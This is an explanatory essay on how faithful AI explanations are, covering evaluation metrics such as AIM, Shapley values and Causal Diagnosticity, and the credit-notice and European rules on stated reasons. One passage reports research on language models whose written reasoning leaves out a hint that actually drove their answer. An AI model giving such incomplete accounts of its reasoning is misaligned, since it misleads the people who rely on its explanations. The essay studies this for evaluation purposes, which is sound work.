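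AIM also seems to favour methods that ignore the direction of an effect. Suppose a model's score is 3x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃. AIM would lower x₁ and x₂ and raise x₃. Changing each by 0.1 would lower the score by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. A signed gradient ranks x₁ first and x₃ last. Changing either lowers the score equally, so this ranking gets no credit at the first step, although all of its signs are right. A ranking by absolute size puts x₂ last and does better. This probably explains why the signed gradient had gaps below 0.01 in four of the five sound and brain-signal settings, where the best-scoring methods all ignored signs. AIM is a reasonable test of which inputs a prediction is sensitive to, but it shouldn't be used to judge effect directions.

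### Whether replacements should respect correlations

Researchers also disagree about whether a replacement should fit the inputs that remain. Take the original film recommender, which ignores night mode, and suppose that all users finish documentaries and have long sessions. Half of them watch late with night mode on, and half watch at midday with it off. To explain user 1's score of 3, SHAP needs an average score for each set of known inputs:

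| Known about user 1 | Night mode and hour vary separately | Night mode and hour always match |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Night mode is on | 2 | 3 |
| It's late | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of late hour | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of night mode | 0 | 0.5 |

Varying the inputs separately shows which ones the recommender's formula uses, and it correctly predicts that turning off night mode would change nothing. But half of the cases it tries are impossible, such as a midday user with night mode on, and a trained model might respond to them strangely, as the version with the odd term does.

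Keeping the inputs matched avoids impossible cases, but it gives night mode half a point for a score it didn't affect. Like AXE's ratings, this may be good enough to predict real users' scores, but it doesn't show which of the two inputs the model uses.

Replacing inputs separately is therefore the better way to decide which ones a model used, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the unusual cases this creates. If nobody can establish that it does, it's safer to change the related inputs together and name them together, as in "the late hour or night mode". This explanation is vaguer, but real users' scores support it.

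### Metrics that rank explanations in opposite orders

Even with an agreed reference value, two metrics can rank the faithfulness of the same explanations differently, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do for user 2. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

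To locate the differences, they write each metric in the form

$$\text{Faithfulness}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

where e is the explanation and ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one. Whoever designs a metric has to make three choices:

- **Comparisons (ν):** which altered inputs to try, and how often. Comprehensiveness uses one, with the named inputs removed.
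- **Assessment (ℓ):** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. For comprehensiveness it is a fall in the score, and for infidelity it is a small error in the predicted fall.
- **Aggregation (𝒜):** how to combine the results. Most metrics take an average, while faithfulness correlation calculates a correlation.

They sort eight metrics into three groups by what an explanation must do to score well:

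| What a good explanation must do | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Its numbers predict or follow the changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Disturbing the inputs it names changes the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC (a deletion test), PGI (which perturbs the top inputs) |
| The inputs it names keep the score high, or disturbing the others changes little | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU (which perturbs the other inputs) |

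Metrics in the same group can still disagree. For example, user 1's margin for film A over film B is 1.5, and two possible rationales for it are {L, S} and {D, L}. Keeping only L and S removes the documentary habit and raises the margin to 3. Keeping only D and L leaves it at 1.5, because S is already 0. Sufficiency ranks {L, S} above {D, L}, since only a fall in the margin counts against an explanation. If PGU perturbs inputs by setting them to 0, it ranks {D, L} first because it penalises any change.

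The choice of comparisons can also affect what a rejected borrower learns. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the credit checks. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

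### Measurement error and different targets

If two programs estimate the same insertion score from different random samples and get 0.61 and 0.64, the gap is measurement error, and running both for longer should shrink it. Extra computation will not reconcile comprehensiveness with sufficiency for user 2, because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement among the eight metrics also comes from measuring different things, since they can reproduce each metric's ranking exactly and the differences remain.

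They leave open which kind of disagreement the reference value causes, and it can probably cause either. Comparing a borrower with an average applicant answers a different question from comparing them with one who was just approved. But if someone wants to know how a classifier would do without part of a picture, and a black square disrupts its output for unrelated reasons, the score is a bad measurement. AIM's check with random rankings is useful because it can catch errors of this kind without requiring agreement on what faithfulness means.

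Other researchers had noticed the disagreement earlier. Tomsett and colleagues, for example, applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image explanations and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Metrics also disagree about language models' written reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava looked at reasoning that counts as unfaithful under one test because it leaves out a hint that affected the answer. Many of these texts were faithful according to other metrics, including more than half in some models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. The distinction is sensible, though a reader who needed to know about the hint would still have been misled.

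Papers sometimes use the same name for different metrics. "Comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" usually measure how far the score falls, but Sun uses them for whether the prediction changes. Removing user 1's documentary habit lowers film A's score by 1, so the habit's comprehensiveness is 1 in the usual version, but 0 in Sun's because film A stays first. Lower is better for the usual sufficiency metric, while higher is better for Sun's, which is 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. Comparing these figures across papers therefore requires checking the formulas.

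### Randomised models and planted factors

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They point out that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against, because finding one would require knowing how the model reasons. Researchers who want to test a metric therefore have to create cases where they know at least part of the correct explanation.

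In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check for explanation methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and generated the explanations again. The network could no longer recognise anything, so explanations that depended on what it had learned should have changed. But some popular image methods produced much the same picture as before.

The check can show that a method is bad, but not that it is good. If an engineer scrambled the film recommender's weights and the service still gave user 1 the explanation "because you watch documentaries", the explanation clearly wouldn't depend on the weights. But a program that printed random reasons would pass, since its output changes every time.

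Researchers can also test a metric on a model in which they have planted a factor, because they then know more of the correct explanation. They can set a small network's weights by hand, as Lee and colleagues did for XAI-Units, or train a model to respond to a trigger word. They then check whether the metric gives a higher score to an explanation that names the planted factor than to one that doesn't. Setting the weights by hand makes the correct explanation certain, unlike training on planted data, but hand-set networks are far simpler than the ones people want explained.

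Knowing a model's whole formula doesn't always settle which explanation is better. We can read every weight in the film recommender, but we can't say that comprehensiveness or sufficiency is wrong about user 2 until we decide what the explanation is meant to show.

### Causal Diagnosticity: editing what a model knows

Planting a reason in a large language model is harder. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do it by editing facts. They make one version of a model in which the singer Rihanna is a researcher and another in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should therefore be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

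A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Causal Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does, with a tie counting as half:

$$D=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[F(u)>F(v)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[F(u)=F(v)]\Bigr)$$

Here Z is the set of pairs, u is the faithful explanation, v is the unfaithful one, and F is the metric. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

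Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks. Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" after an edit has changed some countries' capitals, so that it can rely only on Paris being a city in France. The counting task moves objects between categories without changing the total, and the last task requires using several facts in sequence. In the main experiments, they edited two fairly small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, by putting the new facts in the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves to match the edits.

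They tested these metrics:

- Filler Tokens replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls.
- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, and Adding Mistakes inserts an error. Both also look for a fall in confidence.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and a faithful explanation should leave the confidence unchanged.
- CC-SHAP compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation.
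- Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer.

The table gives the results for Qwen and then Gemma, rounded to two decimal places:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
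| Adding Mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

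Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Simulatability stayed near 0.5 because it gives each explanation a yes-or-no result, so most pairs tie. Filler Tokens dropped to 0.500 on fact-checking with Qwen when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed. This suggests that a metric that measures confidence can be much more informative than one that counts changed answers.

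The results are sensitive to scoring details. In the first version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance. Filler Tokens scored 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma in that version and 0.893 in the published one. In the published version, they note that the results depend heavily on whether a rise in confidence counts against an explanation or counts the same as a fall, which may explain some of the difference.

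### Whether an edited fact means edited reasoning

These scores are meaningful only if the explanations that the researchers label faithful really are faithful. For example, a question might ask how many of an apple, a dog and a grape are fruits, after an edit has made the apple an animal and the dog a fruit. The correct answer is two both before and after the edit, so a model could ignore the edit, count the apple and the grape, and still answer correctly. The explanation labeled faithful, that the dog and the grape are fruits, would then misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

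Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how well the edited model predicted each explanation. It should predict the faithful explanation in each pair better, and on fact-checking it nearly always did. On analogies it did so for fewer than half of the pairs, perhaps because the models had already learned the real capitals so well, and the researchers call their main results for that task unreliable. Even a perfect result would show only that the model had learned the new fact, not that it used the fact to answer. On fact-checking, however, the edit should also change the answer from "yes" to "no", and if it does, the new fact must have had some effect.

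Filler Tokens may also score well just because the correct explanation matches the prompt. The test replaces both explanations with similar rows of dots, so the one that made the model more confident to begin with will usually show the larger fall in confidence. When the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, a model is likely to be more confident after an explanation that repeats this than after one that contradicts it.

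The other experiments give some reason to suspect this. With Qwen, Zaman and Srivastava also edited the model's weights directly, using a method called MEMIT, so that the new fact was no longer in the prompt. Filler Tokens then scored 0.498 on fact-checking, 0.768 on analogies and 0.496 on counting. The fact-checking result may be due to poor edits, since MEMIT worked much less well there. But on counting MEMIT's edits were more reliable than the prompt's, and the score still fell from 0.630 to chance. (Across all the metrics, the two ways of editing differed significantly only on fact-checking, so this is a hint and no more.)

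Explanations that the model wrote itself are closer to what users see. On these, Filler Tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528 across the four tasks, and Paraphrasing did best overall. This doesn't necessarily count against Filler Tokens, because the model's explanations of analogies and counting often left out the edited facts, so it was unclear which explanations were faithful. Testing larger models didn't settle whether Filler Tokens is reliable. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, its score rose from 0.663 to 0.903 on counting but fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on analogies.

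Filler Tokens is therefore a reasonable first choice for checking reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but a high score is not proof of faithfulness. Causal Diagnosticity also can't assess tests that change the question and ask the model for a new explanation, because the new explanation replaces the pair the researchers had prepared. Many tests of self-explanations work this way, including those that insert a word and see whether the model mentions it, so they still need a separate check.

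## Whether an explanation must be faithful, and in which respects

A film service that gives a user a false reason for a recommendation probably does little harm, but a lender that gives a false reason for refusing a loan can leave the applicant working on the wrong problem for a year. Anyone who argues that explanations must be faithful has to explain what is wrong in both cases and which parts of an explanation the requirement covers.

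### The argument for a duty

The argument goes like this:

1. A stated reason is a claim about what the system did.
2. People rely on such claims to contest a decision, correct the records behind it or change their behaviour.
3. A false claim misdirects them when they do.
4. An organisation shouldn't misdirect people who rely on what it tells them about a decision that affects them.
5. So the reasons it states must be true of the system.

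The fourth premise is the moral one, and it is hard to reject. But the conclusion covers only the reasons an organisation states, so a lender that gives no reasons doesn't break this duty. Justifying a law that forces lenders to explain their decisions requires a further premise, for example that people can't contest a decision without knowing its basis.

The other premises hold to different degrees for inputs, effect directions and latent states.

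The argument for faithfulness is strongest for inputs. A lender that lists "late payments" as a reason for its decision is claiming that its model counted them. The applicant can get their credit report and look for payments wrongly recorded as late. If the model had instead reacted to somebody else's debt on the applicant's file, the applicant would check the wrong entries and the error would remain. Leaving out an important input does similar harm, because people tend to assume that a short list gives the main reasons.

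Explanations often imply the direction of an effect. "Because you watch documentaries" suggests that the habit helped film A. Suppose the habit actually reduced film A's lead over film B. If user 1 is tired of films like A and stops finishing documentaries, that lead will grow, which is the opposite of what user 1 wanted. A wrong direction matters less to someone who is only correcting a record, because somebody else's debt should be removed from their file whether the model counted it for or against them.

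An explanation makes a claim about a latent state only if it mentions one. "Because it's late" mentions none, and it is true of user 1's ranking whether the service runs the film recommender or the table of scores that could replace it. People also have less use for claims about latent states, because they can change z only through the inputs.

Still, a false claim about an internal state can waste someone's time. An applicant told "the system inferred that you will soon lose your job" might get a letter from their employer to rebut this, which would be pointless if the system had made no such inference. The duty not to invent internal states is therefore as strong as the duty not to invent inputs, but the case for requiring explanations to mention internal states is much weaker. The main exception is a state that an organisation stores or sells, such as a credit score, because other organisations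 may then use it against the same person.

### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The requirement comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

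The interpretation puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the application failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scoring system, but if it passed and an employee then refused it, they must come from the employee's review.

Lenders also can't just list the factors that hurt the applicant's credit score, because the score may be only one part of the lender's decision. The score differs from the decision in the same way that film A's score differs from its lead over film B.

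The interpretation is less strict about directions. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Because the factor appears in a list of reasons for refusal, the applicant learns that it hurt them, but not which way it would have to change. Applicants can usually guess the direction from common sense, but they could guess wrong if a model marked down people who barely use credit as well as people who use too much. An applicant told only "use of existing credit" might then pay off a card and end up with a worse score.

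Nothing in the interpretation requires a lender to describe its model's internal states.

Shanklin and colleagues give two purposes for these notices. One is to educate applicants about where they fell short so that they can improve their application or correct errors, which matches the argument above. The other is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to state their reasons are less likely to act on illegal ones. That only works if the stated reasons are true, because otherwise a lender could refuse someone for their race and write "insufficient income". This second purpose doesn't depend on what the applicant does with the notice, so it supports a duty of faithfulness even towards people who never read it.

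### False reasons from a drop-down menu

A lender can give false reasons without bad intentions. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a lender can't meet the requirement by ticking a listed reason that wasn't the factor it used.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees at the student loan company Earnest who declined an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the company's models used, such as the rank of an applicant's school. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another.

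Earnest also had a model that generated reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who could not see why the scoring model had declined it and had to infer the reason. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million in a 2025 settlement, which also covered discrimination claims.

That was a state case, and federal enforcement has weakened. In 2022, the CFPB made clear that lenders who use complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as other lenders. It added a circular about the sample forms in 2023, then withdrew both documents in May 2025 along with dozens of others. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but also says the bureau won't prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

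CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because of its unequal results, even without intent to discriminate. The rule left the notice requirements in place, as Shanklin and colleagues note. It took effect on 21 July 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that a lawsuit against it will continue into 2027. Without the effects test, the law relies more on its ban on intentional discrimination, which is the kind the notices were mainly meant to discourage.

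### Which reasons a short notice should name

Even a lender that knows its model perfectly has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. In the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5 points higher than an approved applicant with none of them.

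To see what's at stake, suppose the lender approves anyone who scores no more than 6 above that approved applicant:

| Factor | Shapley value | Score if only this factor is corrected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Late payments | 3 | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 7 | Refuse |

A two-reason notice based on Shapley values therefore names the two factors that wouldn't change the decision if corrected individually. It leaves out credit use, even though correcting a wrong record of it would get the applicant the loan.

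A reasonable argument for the Shapley values is that they don't count the joint effect twice. This argument makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. However, the official interpretation doesn't require this meaning, and a notice doesn't report shares.

An explanation that used individual effects instead would miss the penalty completely if the model added the 4 points when either problem was present, just as one-at-a-time tests miss user 2's late hour and short sessions. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the educational purpose counts against the Shapley ranking but doesn't provide a rule to replace it.

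A lender could avoid much of the problem by testing pairs of factors as well as single ones, and by naming a pair together when its effect is joint. The lender in this example could truthfully give "your short credit history combined with your heavy use of credit" as one reason. It could also list all four factors, since the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons and only advises that more than four are unlikely to help. But real models often use far more than four factors, so most lenders will still have to choose which ones to list.

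The interpretation's methods for choosing factors don't help when factors interact. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark. This assumes that each factor has its own score, which is true of a traditional scorecard, but a model in which two factors interact has no separate score for either.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and to let them correct mistakes. This partly makes up for a badly chosen list of principal reasons, since the applicant above could find the wrong record of credit use even though the notice left it out. But a complete list of data doesn't show which items mattered, so it works better as an addition to the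 principal reasons than as a replacement.

### What European law asks for

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month. The refusal rested on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked for the reasons (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Scholars had disagreed about whether this meant a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed (*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, 2026).

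In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with the first camp. Paragraph 66, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes this a requirement of faithfulness, because a company couldn't meet it by describing how such systems usually work or what would have been a good reason.

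The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't hand over its algorithm or describe every step of the calculation. A short explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. For user 1, "Film A came first because it's late, although your documentary habit counted against it" is short, clear and right about both inputs.

Companies often reply that their models are trade secrets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this no longer justifies a blanket refusal. The company has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator with access to the model could rerun it to check whether the explanation is faithful, which the customer can't do.

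The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court reads this broadly enough to include a credit score that the lender gives a determining role. Two other European laws extend the right in certain cases. One of them, a revised Consumer Credit Directive that has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. It lets consumers ask for a clear explanation, human involvement and a review of the decision.

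Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and insurance. People affected can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them this right. An employer could correctly describe the role of its ranking software ("it produced a shortlist, and a manager chose from it") without explaining why the software ranked one applicant low. How much more Article 86 requires will depend on how courts interpret "main elements".

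Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which covers recommender systems on online platforms, requires much less. Platforms must state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why those criteria matter more than others. The article covers platforms that spread what their users post, such as TikTok, so a film service with its own catalogue is probably exempt.

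If the film service did have to comply, it might write, "We consider the time of day, the length of your recent sessions and whether you finish documentaries." That would be true, but user 1 wouldn't learn from it that the documentary habit counted against film A. It's also hard to say which criterion is most significant, because late evening adds two points to film A for some users and nothing for others.

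The rules compare roughly as follows:

| Rule | Inputs | Effect directions | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Every principal reason | Named factors must have hurt the applicant, but the lender need not say how | Not required |
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | Which personal data the company used | How it used them | Only as far as the "procedure and principles" involve them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision's main elements | Not specified | Not specified |
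| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main criteria, for the platform in general | Not specified | Not specified |

### Counterfactuals as a substitute

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) that people can get what they need without an account of how the model works. They would give a refused applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. If x is the applicant's data, f the model, y′ the result they wanted and d a measure of distance, the explanation describes the solution to

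$$\min_{x'}\, d(x,x') \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=y'$$

The idea has had some influence. In its press release on the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result, as SmarterArticles points out.

In the credit example, the counterfactual "With lighter use of credit, you would have been approved" is true and more useful than the Shapley notice. Counterfactuals also avoid claims about latent states. "If it weren't late, film B would have come first" is true for user 1 whatever the program computes between input and output.

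But a counterfactual is still a claim about the model, and it's faithful only if the model would have given the other result. Wachter and colleagues offer a narrower claim that is easier to check, not an alternative to faithfulness.

The narrowness of counterfactuals is also a weakness. Suppose a model rejects an applicant after illegally subtracting points because of their race. The explanation "You would have been approved with £3,000 more income" could be true and still completely hide the discrimination. A counterfactual can therefore serve the educational purpose of a credit notice while defeating its anti-discrimination purpose.

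The advice can also fail for reasons outside the model being explained. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that the model may have changed by the time they apply again. For instance, a refused applicant can't lengthen their credit history by next month.

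### When a justification is enough

A justification gives good reasons for an outcome without claiming that they produced it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that credit scoring needs justifiable AI rather than explainable AI. The argument has some merit, because even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a decision that nobody should have made. But a justification can't replace the real reasons for a credit refusal, since a lender that refused an applicant because of their race could often find a respectable justification in the applicant's file.

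A justification is usually fine for a film recommendation. Few people want to contest a recommendation, and a bad one wastes an evening at most. The service could write "An award-winning documentary, only 50 minutes long" under film A without making any claim about the film's ranking.

Adding the word "because" to a description under a recommendation turns it into a claim about the system. Low stakes are a good reason to demand less explanation, but they don't justify a false one, since the service can just drop the claim. The service should also check how people read the description, because some will take any text under a recommendation as the reason for it.

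### Whether mandatory explanations can backfire

Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use game theory to question laws that require full explanations. They model two competing companies, consumers who differ from one another and a regulator who wants to maximise total welfare. In their model, forcing both companies to explain their decisions fully can leave companies and consumers worse off than letting the companies choose how much to explain.

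A result like this depends on the model's assumptions about competition, so it shows that harm is possible rather than likely. It's also an objection only to requiring complete explanations, since a law could let companies compete on how much they explain while forbidding them to give false reasons. Regulation B is already close to this. It requires lenders to give a short list of accurate reasons and lets them say more.

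### How much choice post-hoc methods leave

A more serious problem is that a company can often choose among several technically defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They call a context adversarial when the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do. The company picks the explanation method, its settings and the reference value, and the applicant usually has no way to check the result.

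The credit example shows how much room this leaves. Here are the two largest Shapley values for the same applicant and the same model, compared with three different approved applicants. None of the three has late payments or recent credit checks, and they all get the same score:

| Approved applicant used for comparison | Largest | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Long history, light use of credit | Late payments, 3 | Credit checks, 2.5 |
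| Short history, light use of credit | Use of credit, 4 | Late payments, 3 |
| Long history, heavy use of credit | Credit history, 4 | Late payments, 3 |

A lender that wanted to avoid complaints about its records of credit use could choose the first or third comparison, and every number in its calculation would be correct.

Regulators could narrow the choice by requiring lenders to fix the method and the reference value in advance and use them for every applicant. Shanklin and colleagues' preference for a comparison close to the approval threshold would be a sensible starting point, although all three applicants in the table could be equally close to it. A regulator could also check the stated reasons by rerunning the model on a sample of refusals. The same access would let it test the model for discrimination directly, which would be more reliable than reading the explanations. Regulators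 would then rely less on explanations, but applicants would still need reasons for their own refusals.

### Using readable models instead

Rudin (2019) draws a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, people can't trust it, since they don't know whether their own case is among the other 10%.

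Rudin says that readable models are often no less accurate than unreadable ones when the data have meaningful, well-organised features, as in a credit file or a criminal record. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using a person's age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used. She proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well.

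The argument for using a readable model is strong for credit. The lender loses little or nothing if the readable model is as accurate, and the reasons given to the applicant no longer depend on an approximation. The argument is weaker for images, text and long viewing histories, where individual inputs mean little by themselves. OpenAI's sparse language models, for example, became easier to read but less capable.

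Using a readable model also doesn't settle which reasons a lender should give. The credit model that Shanklin and colleagues describe is readable and has only three terms, yet it isn't obvious which two factors belong in the notice. Suppose a simple scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. People just above the pass mark average 30 and 18, while all applicants average 24 and 27. The applicant is furthest behind the first group on income and furthest behind the second on credit history. The CFPB accepts either comparison, so the lender may put either factor first.

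An applicant who has the scorecard can see both gaps and work out what a correction would do. With an unreadable model, the applicant has to rely on the lender's choice of reasons unless somebody with access reruns the model for them.
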